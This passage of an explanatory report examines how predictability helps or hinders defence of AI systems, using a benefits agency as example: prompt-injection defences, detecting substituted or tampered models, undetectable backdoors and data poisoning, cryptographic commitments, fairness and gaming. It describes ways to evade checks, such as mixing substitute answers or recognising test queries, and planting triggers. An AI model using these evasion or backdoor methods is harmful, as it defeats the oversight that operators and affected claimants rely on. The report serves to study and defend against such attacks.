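CaMeL also relies on the user being honest. If claimants could give the agent instructions directly, for example through a chat service, the planning LLM would treat an attacker's request as trusted. The agency would need another way to limit what those requests could do.

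The software that tracks data can also miss indirect influence, as Garby, Gordon and Sands pointed out in 2026. For example, a program might set a value to "urgent" only if a letter contains a certain phrase. The word "urgent" comes from the trusted program, but the letter determines whether the value is set, and CaMeL may still label the result as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so untrusted data might influence an instruction even though the design forbids it.

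### Checking the result before using it

An agency can also specify in advance what an agent's result must look like and let the agent choose its own steps. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose this for software development and call it a deterministic envelope. The LLM can work differently each time, but its result remains a draft until it passes a fixed check.

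Before the run, the developers choose which properties of the result matter and which conditions they must meet. The LLM can't change these conditions while it works. If y is the result, π(y) is the list of its relevant properties, and C is the set of conditions, the rule is:

accept y if, and only if, π(y) satisfies C

Two results with the same relevant properties count as equivalent, even if their wording or code is different.

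Mandl and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. The system accepts the agent's work only if it meets seven conditions, which include passing the existing tests, using only approved software libraries and leaving the acceptance tests unchanged. In one imagined run, the agent meets all seven and the system accepts its code. In another, the agent uses an unapproved library, so the system rejects the result even though the code may work. In a third, the agent produces different code with the same relevant properties, and the system also accepts it.

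This proposal has no experiment behind it, and it deals with ordinary variation, not attacks. But a similar check could limit what a hidden instruction achieves. The agency could hold an agent's changes in a draft and accept them only if they alter nothing except the right claimant's address. The check would then reject a change to the bank details, whatever led the agent to make it.

The check covers only the properties that someone thought to include. Mandl and colleagues give the example of account numbers in lower-case letters. If the conditions don't mention them, one accepted version of the program might allow such numbers while another rejects them. This might be a minor nuisance when inputs vary in ordinary ways, but an attacker would look for such gaps.

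Mandl and colleagues want a check before any action that is hard to reverse, such as when an agency sends an email rather than just drafting it. They also note that if another LLM does the check, its verdict can vary too, and that LLM might also be open to manipulation.

It is harder to check whether a letter explains a drop in income than whether an agent changed the right field. Mandl and colleagues suggest accepting results that are hard to check but easy to reverse, then reviewing some of them afterwards. That may be enough for ordinary errors, which recur across many claims. But an agency that reviewed one claim in 50 at random would miss a single manipulated letter 98% of the time. For results that are hard to check and irreversible, Mandl and colleagues recommend having a person approve them or not using an LLM for that step.

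## Can predictable outputs reveal that a system has been tampered with?

The defences against forged payslips and hidden instructions depend on the benefits agency running the software it chose. When the bribed technician swaps the model file for one that favours certain bank details, the agency is no longer running that software. Rerunning claims and comparing the scores might expose him.

For that to work, four premises have to hold:

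1. The agency has a trusted baseline, such as a clean copy of the model or scores that it recorded before anyone could interfere.
2. An untouched model's scores vary little from run to run, or the agency knows how much they vary.
3. The tampering changes the scores of claims that the agency checks.
4. The tamperer can't recognise the checks. If he could, his copy could give honest scores whenever somebody was testing it.

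Careful engineering can secure much of the first two, but the other two depend on the choices of the tamperer, who will try to make them false.

### How many checks are enough?

The simplest check uses reference outputs, which are outputs that someone recorded from a trusted version of the system. The agency keeps a set of old claims with their original scores, runs them again every week and compares the results. Suppose its model is deterministic, so that a single different score proves that something has changed. If the tampering affects a share f of claims and the agency picks n claims at random, the chance that it misses every affected claim is:

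(1 − f)^n

If tampering changes 1% of scores, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one changed score, because the chance of finding none is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If tampering changes a smaller fraction f of scores, the same 95% chance requires about 3/f checks.

| Share of scores changed | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
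| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If the technician has 200 customers among a million claims, or one in 5,000, the agency would need about 15,000 checks, which is manageable for a computer. The checks have to be on current claims. If the 
technician found his first customer this spring and the agency reruns only last year's claims, none of those claims contains the right bank details, so no number of checks will find the tampering.

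The agency needs more checks if the model isn't deterministic. Suppose 2% of an untouched model's scores differ from the reference for harmless reasons such as rounding. In 299 checks, the agency should expect about six mismatches even without tampering. Tampering with 1% of claims would raise the mismatch rate from 2% to about 3%. To detect that rise with 95% probability, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agency would need roughly 2,700 checks, nine times as many.

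The agency can measure normal variation by running the same cases many times. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may be enough for a language model, because the number of tokens whose probability is well away from 0 and 1 roughly indicates how much an answer would vary between runs. The agency could also pick test questions for which the model is nearly certain of every word. This would reduce false alarms, but a small change to the model would seldom alter those answers.

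### When another company runs the model

Exact comparison of outputs is often impossible when a customer pays another company to run a model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used greedy decoding to put 100 questions to services that offered two small open models. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

Such services have a motive to cheat, because a large model is expensive to run and they can save money by secretly answering with a smaller one. They can also quantise the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. Either way, the provider is tampering with the system its customer paid for. Cai and colleagues point out, however, that some providers may switch models only to cope with heavy demand.

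Crude comparisons miss this kind of change. On a general knowledge test, the original Llama 3 70B averaged 78.2% and a quantised version 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their quantised versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

### Comparing many answers at once

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a more sensitive comparison for models whose answers vary. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

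Their measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let A be the average number of matches between two trusted answers, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one of each. The distance is:

D = A + B − 2C

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a trusted answer and a service answer also match at 12 positions, D is 0. If they match at only 10, D is 4.

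Chance will usually make D differ slightly from zero, even when the service matches the trusted copy. To find out by how much, the customer can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, calculate D again, and repeat this many times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the customer concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantising the model and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test was much less likely to catch a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

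Gao and colleagues also trained a model further on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on passages from Wikipedia. Even after one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Ordinary retraining on one subject can therefore detectably change a model's outputs on another, which helps a tester who doesn't know what a tamperer was trying to change.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 paid services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced with the weights (the values set during training) published by Meta, the models' developer. The researchers limited the chance of a false alarm to 1% per service, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's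 model, did.

One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication. A failed test also doesn't reveal the reason. The provider may have quantised the model on purpose or got a setting wrong.

A provider who expects such a test can mix answers from the genuine model with answers from a cheaper substitute. D is a squared distance, so if 20% of answers come from the substitute, D falls to 0.2², or 4%, of what it would be if all of them did. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, the test then did no better than chance. They also found that, even without mixing, it caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also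 estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. On one of them, the models labelled GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically different from those of the official models on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

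### Recomputing the provider's work

A customer who has the model's weights can check the calculation as well as the text. A cryptographic proof of the whole calculation would be the strongest evidence, but *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a provider using one existing method would need about 23 days to produce it for a 2,000-token answer. The paper proposes a check that requires much less computation.

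Before a model picks each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Under TOPLOC, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte record. The customer runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the text, and compares the resulting activations with the record.

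The method uses the largest activations because rounding disturbs them least. A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and digits, which give its precise value. The customer rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents are wrong or if the digits differ too much. Runs without tampering had at most 28 wrong exponents, even on different chips and software. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents were wrong, and when they used a different model, at least 125 were wrong.

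TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing errors from the same experiments, which makes a perfect score easier to get. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They expect slight retraining and very small changes to the prompt to be harder to detect.

A bigger weakness is that a provider can write the answer with a cheap model, then run it through the genuine one to produce the record. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that this works with any text. The record shows that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it wrote it.

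One method checks how each token was chosen. The provider and the customer agree on a random seed. The provider's decoder adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The customer can use the same seed to work out which token the decoder should have picked.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model that reads claimants' letters gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1. If the seed adds 0.31 to "yes" and 1.30 to "no", the totals are 2.31 and 2.30, so "yes" should win. If the provider returned "no", rounding might explain it, because the gap is only 0.01. If the seed instead adds 0.20 to "no", its total is 1.20 and the gap is 1.11, far too large for rounding to explain. In the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues averaged the gaps over many tokens.

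Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected a model quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and most subtler changes within a few thousand. It was less effective when the customer accepted results from several kinds of chip. In that case, it couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 for one model.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried an attack in which they adjusted a quantised model's temperature until the average probability of its tokens looked normal. A simpler statistical check then performed near chance, but DiFR still detected the model, because matching an average is much easier than matching a particular sequence of tokens.

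The same methods can also detect accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Exact checks and statistical ones

With batch-invariant software and the same type of chip as the provider, the customer can run the model once and require an identical result. Otherwise, the customer has to allow for harmless differences.

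Statistics are enough to catch quantisation because it slightly disturbs the whole calculation, so evidence builds up with each token. They are less suitable for detecting the technician's copy, which changes only one score in 5,000. An average over many claims would hide the change, but an exact check would expose it the first time the agency reran an affected claim. Without exact results, the agency can look for rare, large gaps, which Karvonen and colleagues recommend monitoring alongside the average.

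The agency could catch every changed score by rerunning every claim on a trusted copy, but then it could use the copy's scores instead. These checks save money only if the agency runs them on a sample.

Choosing the baseline takes some judgement. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one model, switching between two common programs for running it changed the output about as much as a mild form of quantisation did. They leave customers to decide whether to accept such a difference. Their method and TOPLOC also need the model's weights, so outside customers can't use either on a closed model. Those customers can only compare a service's answers with those from the developer's own service, or with answers the service gave earlier, when someone may already have altered the model.

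### Keeping the checks secret

Cai and colleagues describe a provider who recognises questions from well-known tests and sends them to the genuine model, while a cheaper model handles everything else. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar problem with checks at temperature zero, which are convenient because they don't need a shared seed. A provider could use the genuine model only at that temperature. At the benefits agency, the technician may be able to open the folder of reference claims. If he can, his copy only needs to return the recorded scores for those claims to pass the check.

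The agency can avoid this by choosing what to check after the work is done. If the provider has to use a known seed for every answer, the agency can pick some of last week's answers at random and recompute them. The provider couldn't have treated those answers differently, because nobody had chosen them yet, and it can't change them afterwards, because the agency already has them. This works well against a provider that cheats on a large share of requests, but a random sample is unlikely to catch tampering that affects very few answers.

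### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The technician's copy has a crude one, triggered by his customers' bank details. A more skilled tamperer would choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. If one input in a billion contains it, the agency needs about 3 billion random checks. If a random input has one chance in 2^128 of containing it, about as likely as guessing a typical cryptographic key, the agency needs about 10^39 checks, far more than any computer could run.

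Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that tampering can evade more than random checks. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The model passes all the bank's accuracy tests, but the company can sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

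Their first theorem is about testers who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Under that assumption, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor with two properties:

- Anyone with a secret key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different output.
- Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and the altered classifier disagree, using any feasible amount of computing.

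"Feasible" here means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Someone with unlimited time could still find a difference by trying every possibility.

The second property holds even if the tester can compare the altered classifier with the original on inputs she chooses. A perfect baseline and a fully deterministic model don't help, because the tampering never changes an answer she can check.

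The second theorem covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for some simple types of model, such as a network with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features, and the proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. The malicious trainer uses the agreed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Nobody without the key can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one in feasible time. The theorem doesn't extend to today's language models, and it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with a model this way.

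The owner may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that uses random noise to mask a small trigger, similar to the smoothing that Cohen and colleagues used against altered images. However, the owner has to know how large a change the trigger can make to the input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare a trigger that still works despite it.

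### A few hundred documents

The trainer in these theorems controls how the model learns. An outsider without that control can try to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for example by publishing documents that developers later collect from the web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

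Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and tried to make each produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

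In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The model stayed in English when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar phrase, so a tester could come very close to the trigger and see nothing unusual.

The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and the researchers placed the poisoned documents in the data themselves, so these results don't show that an attacker could do the same to a leading commercial model. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. But the finding about how many documents an attack needs is still worrying, because developers who collect more data give an attacker more places to hide the same 250.

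*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that there is a limit to how well an attacker can hide a backdoor planted by poisoning training data. The attacker has to train the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of examples can train a program to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it either. In tests on four language models, Kaneko could plant and recover a simple secret trigger but could do neither with a cryptographically hard one.

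This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their trainer hides the secret by means other than the labels. It is little help to someone who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor, since the defender needs the weights and a supply of inputs already known to trigger the backdoor. But an agency that had caught enough fraudsters exploiting a poisoned model could study their claims, work out the trigger and look for others who had used the same trigger.

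### Checking the file itself

Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem applies only to testers who rely on outputs. If the agency has the original model file, it can easily compare files instead by using a cryptographic hash. The agency records the hash when it accepts the model and computes it again each morning. The technician's copy would have a different hash and fail the first check, however rarely its scores differed from the original's. This check doesn't require a deterministic model or any test claims.

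The check is reliable only if the technician cannot change the recorded hash. The agency also needs hashes of the settings and the surrounding code, because the technician could leave the model alone and alter the program that passes on its scores. It must also make sure that the file it checks is the one the server uses.

With a paid service, the customer can't inspect that file. Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify what software and model they are running. In their test, this reduced a server's text output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. The provider has to cooperate, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know the correct model's hash.

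A digital signature also identifies who approved a file. The developer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the developer signed that exact file.

Neither a hash nor a signature can show that the original model was clean. If the company that trained the model planted a backdoor before delivery, the agency will record the hash of the backdoored model, the company's signature will be valid, and every later check will pass. The corrupt caseworker's invented findings would also go undetected, because they enter the model when the agency retrains it and records a new hash.

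Records of origin go back further, to the data, code and settings that produced the model. Hatta notes that outsiders who have only the weights can't verify that the stated training process produced them. He proposes reproducible builds, an established practice in open-source software, in which anyone who starts from the declared inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical result. If a trainer had departed from the record, the rebuilt model would not match the delivered one. Hatta cites a project that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, but repeating the training of a large language model is extremely expensive.

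The record would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a trainer can hide a backdoor in them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that the trainer prove they were drawn fairly. But even with those protections, rebuilding a model from poisoned data gives the same poisoned model. Even if the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study matched its records perfectly, someone would still have to find 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens of text.

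## Does predictability prevent unfair decisions and misuse by those who run or use a system?

Hashes and signatures help protect the benefits agency from a corrupt technician, but claimants may also need protection from the agency. The German Federal Government wanted to prevent discrimination and improper use as well as manipulation. The people who run a system can discriminate or use it improperly without tampering with anything.

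Predictability could help if the agency fixes its rule in advance and has to apply it to everybody. Two claimants in the same circumstances should then get the same result, as with legal precedent. If the agency pays a manager's cousin whose claim scored 85, while every other claim with that score goes to a caseworker, anyone who can compare the cases will see that the payment broke the rule. They will also see if managers secretly change how claims are handled halfway through the year. But a claimant normally sees only her own case, and someone has to decide which circumstances count as the same.

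### Deciding who is similar

Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a mathematical condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them for the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the only outcomes are payment and referral to a caseworker, D is the difference between the two people's chances of referral. If two claimants are 0.05 apart and one has a 30% chance of referral, the other's chance must be between 25% and 35%.

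The agency's deterministic rule would fail this test. A claim that scores 69.8 has no chance of referral and one that scores 70.2 is certain of it, so D is 1. The condition allows that only if the two claimants are as different as any two people can be. The agency could satisfy it by letting the chance of referral rise gradually with the score and drawing lots, but claimants near the old threshold would then find their own results harder to predict. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a version for numerical predictions that also lets the difference between them slightly exceed the limit. A deterministic score can meet that version, but the jump returns once the agency applies a threshold.

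A bigger difficulty is choosing the distance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the condition with Aristotle's "justice as consistency", but notes that the people who set the policy have to define similarity and that a definition suited to one context may not suit another. The forms may also contain too little information. Two claimants can report the same fall in income when one has lost a contract and the other is seriously ill, and the form may not record the reason.

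If the agency sets the distances itself, it can declare the residents of two districts very different and then treat them differently without breaking the condition. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) therefore supports setting the distance from outside, and mentions a human arbiter as an alternative. But a million claimants form about 500 billion pairs, so an arbiter could judge only a sample, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* notes that no method based on sampling can guarantee the condition for every pair.

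### A rule in a sealed envelope

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a more modest standard that doesn't require anyone to measure similarity. They call it procedural regularity, meaning that an authority makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. It has four parts:

- The authority uses the same rule for every decision.
- It settles and records the full rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
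- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If a decision involves chance, no interested party controls the random values.

Publishing the rule would not prove any of this, because a claimant still couldn't tell whether the agency had used it in her case. Publishing every claim as well would expose private data, and the agency may want to keep the rule secret so that applicants can't game it.

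Kroll and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A program turns a file into a short fingerprint and a secret opening key. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and the file's owner can't later produce a different file that matches it. An ordinary hash also identifies a file, but it doesn't hide short messages well. Someone with the hash of a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. A commitment prevents this by mixing in random data.

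At the benefits agency, this could work as follows.

1. In December, the agency settles the model, the threshold of 70 and the code that connects them. It computes a commitment to all three, called A, and publishes it in an official gazette.
2. In March, a claimant submits her form. The model gives it a score of 62, so the agency pays. It computes a commitment to the form, called B, and another to the decision, called C.
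3. The agency produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that the rule in A, applied to the form in B, gives the decision in C, without revealing any of the three. The agency also gives the claimant the opening keys for B and C, so she can confirm that B contains the form she sent.
4. If she later goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open A. An expert can then read the rule and check it against the fingerprint from December.

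Suppose a manager secretly lowers the threshold to 50 for the claimant's district, so her claim goes to a caseworker. The agency can't produce a valid proof for this decision, because under the rule in A it would have paid her. If it publishes a second commitment for the district, everyone can see it is using two rules.

This works without anyone outside the agency having to predict a score. The claimant learns afterwards that the December rule decided her case. The German strategy's word for retracing a result describes this better than the English "predictable".

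The agency could still refuse to open A, or publish a fingerprint that it can't open. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish this and assume the worst about the contents, much as courts do when a party destroys evidence. They acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Proofs about a small scoring model should take much less computation than proofs about a language model, because the scoring model itself needs far less.

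The proof covers the calculation but not the truth of the data. The claimant can check her own form, but she may not know whether a warning that another office attached to her file is genuine. The proof also doesn't show whether a caseworker treats her unfairly after a correct referral, or whether managers pass her score to an authority that has no right to it.

### Drawing lots honestly

When decisions are random, a dishonest official can easily pass off a deliberate choice as chance. Suppose the agency randomly selects one in every 100 paid claims for a detailed audit, and an official wants to harass a particular claimant. He can rerun the draw until her claim comes up, and the draw he keeps will look the same as an honest one. With 299 attempts, he has a 95% chance of selecting her claim at least once, and a computer can run that many draws almost instantly.

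Fixing a seed makes the draw repeatable, but an official could still choose the seed. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several values, such as a secret number the agency committed to long before, a number the claimant writes on her form, and an identifier the agency can't change. The agency then can't choose its number to suit hers. It may also have to commit to the order in which it handles claims, since an official could otherwise rearrange the queue to give a particular claim the random value he wanted.

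They mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that ran the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. Their main example is the lottery through which the United States offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The lottery for 2012 initially reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management, not fraud. Some applicants suspect favouritism anyway, and winners may face reprisals from people who believe they worked secretly for the American government. The software takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw to check the result.

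Kroll and colleagues propose rebuilding the visa lottery with cryptographic commitments and proofs. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court-ordered surveillance, so that judges, police and companies could prove their actions were consistent without revealing who was under surveillance. Both designs are meant to keep operators honest, but neither shows how often real operators would cheat without them.

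### A consistent injustice

A biased rule can pass all of these checks. Suppose the December rule adds 20 points to each claim from a poor district. The agency applies it to everyone who lives there, and every proof is valid. Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity doesn't make the rule itself good policy.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove some properties of the rule. The agency could prove, for instance, that a decision would have been the same if the claimant's gender were reversed. But a rule can single people out without naming them, for example by giving extra points for a combination of postcode, gender and birth month that may fit only one person. Someone has to think of a suspicious property before the agency can prove that the rule lacks it.

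Unequal treatment may also become clear only when someone compares results across many people. Claimants can't do this by checking their own decisions, and those who benefit from a departure from the rules have little reason to report it. The German Federal Government considered using auditors for this purpose, along with standards for auditing and for assessing a system's effects. These measures would address the content of a rule, which consistency doesn't change.

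### Equally accurate models, different people

Even a rule with no bias against any group can be arbitrary for an individual. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example of four models that each classify 75 of the same 100 people correctly. Any two of the models disagree about 50 people, and there is no one about whom all four agree. An agency could pick one of the four and apply it with perfect consistency, but it couldn't justify that choice by accuracy, because all four are equally accurate.

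Marx and colleagues then measured the effect on real records, the best known of which come from COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers built the most accurate simple model they could for predicting a new arrest, which was wrong 32.7% of the time on the records used to build it. They searched for similar models whose error rate was no more than one percentage point higher. One of these changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people got a different prediction from at least one of them.

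Across eight datasets, the share of people affected by the choice of model ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of violent crime from COMPAS data, the share was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people, so an arbitrary choice of model can burden one group more than another.

The 44% is a worst case, because a person is counted if even one model among a vast number conflicts. When Marx and colleagues tried 1,100 models built with standard software, only 10% of people were affected, and switching models changed at most 7% of predictions. Developers who compare a few ordinary alternatives would therefore see much less disagreement. But an operator who wants a model that flags particular people can search as thoroughly as the researchers did. The agency could choose such a model, commit to it in December and follow it all year. Committing in advance offers little protection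 when many of the same people claim every year, because the agency can already tell whom the model is likely to flag.

Better accuracy leaves less room for this. Two models that answer yes or no can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If the best model is wrong 32.7% of the time, another model with an error rate within one percentage point can differ from it on at most 66.4% of predictions. The limit falls to 11% if the best model is wrong 5% of the time.

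Two models can also make the same decisions but estimate very different risks for the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, but one puts the risk in one case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If an agency lowered its threshold to 30%, only the second model would flag that case.

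Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied typical rather than worst-case disagreement between models. They trained 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS records. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but their predictions for another person were evenly split. Each model was deterministic, so rerunning any one of them would not have revealed the split.

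Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B₀ of B models answer no and B₁ answer yes, it is:

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. If 80 of 100 models would refer a claim and 20 would pay it, self-consistency is 0.68. With a more flexible type of model, about half of the people in the COMPAS test scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, which means their predictions depended more or less on which training sample happened to be chosen. Scores were almost the same across racial groups. This doesn't contradict the gap that Marx and colleagues found, because they used a different measure and found it in predictions of violent crime.

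Cooper and colleagues propose training many models and giving an answer only when enough of them agree. With 101 models and a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, at least 87 must give the same answer. Otherwise the system abstains, and a person can decide. On a benchmark made from American census records, a single model was wrong about 17% of the time. The combined system was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, and the error rate on the cases it declined was close to 40%, so declining them avoided many mistakes.

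This would show the agency which decisions would otherwise be arbitrary and give it a reason to refer those cases. It could lead to many referrals, since almost half of the COMPAS cases would fall below the minimum. A second version of the method averages groups of models first and abstains less often, but its error rate on the census benchmark was 14%. Neither version corrects an error on which all the models agree.

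### The same rule everywhere

A good candidate whom one employer rejects for an odd reason can apply to another, but if every employer uses the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this systemic exclusion and measures it as the share of applicants whom every firm screens out. The paper credits the concern to Creel and Hellman, among others.

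Suppose each firm accepts the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were random and independent, about 5.6% of applicants (0.75^10) would be rejected by all ten of ten firms, and about 0.3% by all twenty of twenty. If every firm used one model that always ranked people the same way for the same job, they would all reject the same 75%, however many firms there were. In the study, using different models from one company, or the newest models from several, led to somewhat more exclusion than using models chosen at random, but these differences were fairly small compared with the effect of all firms using a single model. The measure doesn't consider whether applicants were suited to the job, and rejecting an unsuitable person everywhere may be reasonable.

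*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found systemic rejection in data from algorithms that employers use. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That figure alone is weak evidence, since the share would be higher with ten independent employers who each accepted a quarter of applicants. The clustering of rejections is stronger evidence, because it was greater than independent decisions would explain. In an earlier study, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, a model that assumed independent decisions predicted the rate of total rejection very accurately.

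Bias can spread in the same way. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research showing that discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between employers, so an applicant rejected by one might do better at another. If employers used the same or similar language models, they could instead exclude the same applicants.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a job applicant who discovered that all the firms he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. It also presents Creel's argument that people in his position could reasonably reject such a system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion, not just shift it to other people. This requirement matters because giving every firm a different arbitrary rule could lead to more bad decisions overall.

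A benefits claimant usually has nowhere else to apply. If every office uses the same model, she gains protection from an official who dislikes her, but she also loses the chance that a second office will decide her case differently. An appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the model could restore part of that chance.

### Users with bad purposes

Consistency also affects whether users can misuse a system. If a model refuses a forbidden request only most of the time, a user who tries many times may eventually get it to comply. A perfectly consistent refusal would prevent this for the requests it covers.

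But a predictable system can serve a harmful purpose just as dependably as a good one. If the agency illegally passes its scores to the immigration authorities, who use them to choose which families to investigate, stable and well-calibrated scores are more useful to the authorities.

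## When does predictability help the person trying to manipulate a system?

Dependable scores help an authority that misuses them, and they also help an applicant who wants to evade screening. If he knows that every claim scoring above 70 goes to a caseworker, and roughly which answers raise the score, he can plan his answers before submitting the form, whereas he would have to guess if the system were erratic.

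Research on this problem concerns deliberate behaviour, but most of it is mathematics and simulations, and few results come from observing real applicants.

### A game with a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of the number of books in a pupil's home, which is closely related to success at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads. This is gaming, which means gaining an unintended advantage without breaking any rule.

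Hardt and colleagues treat it as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule, then each applicant may change the details that the rule measures. An applicant whose true details are x chooses the version y that gives the highest value of:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it rejects it, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected applicant makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, if that cost is less than 2. The operator wants each decision to be correct for the applicant's original details.

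Suppose the benefits agency scores claims in whole numbers, and that without gaming, a threshold of 70 perfectly separates the claims it should pay at once from those a caseworker should see. Avoiding the caseworker is worth 90 euros to a claimant, and each point off the score costs 30 euros in time or advice. Claimants will lower their scores by one or two points, but not by three, because that would cost as much as they gain. If the agency publishes the threshold, claims that deserve a 71 or 72 will be paid without a caseworker seeing them.

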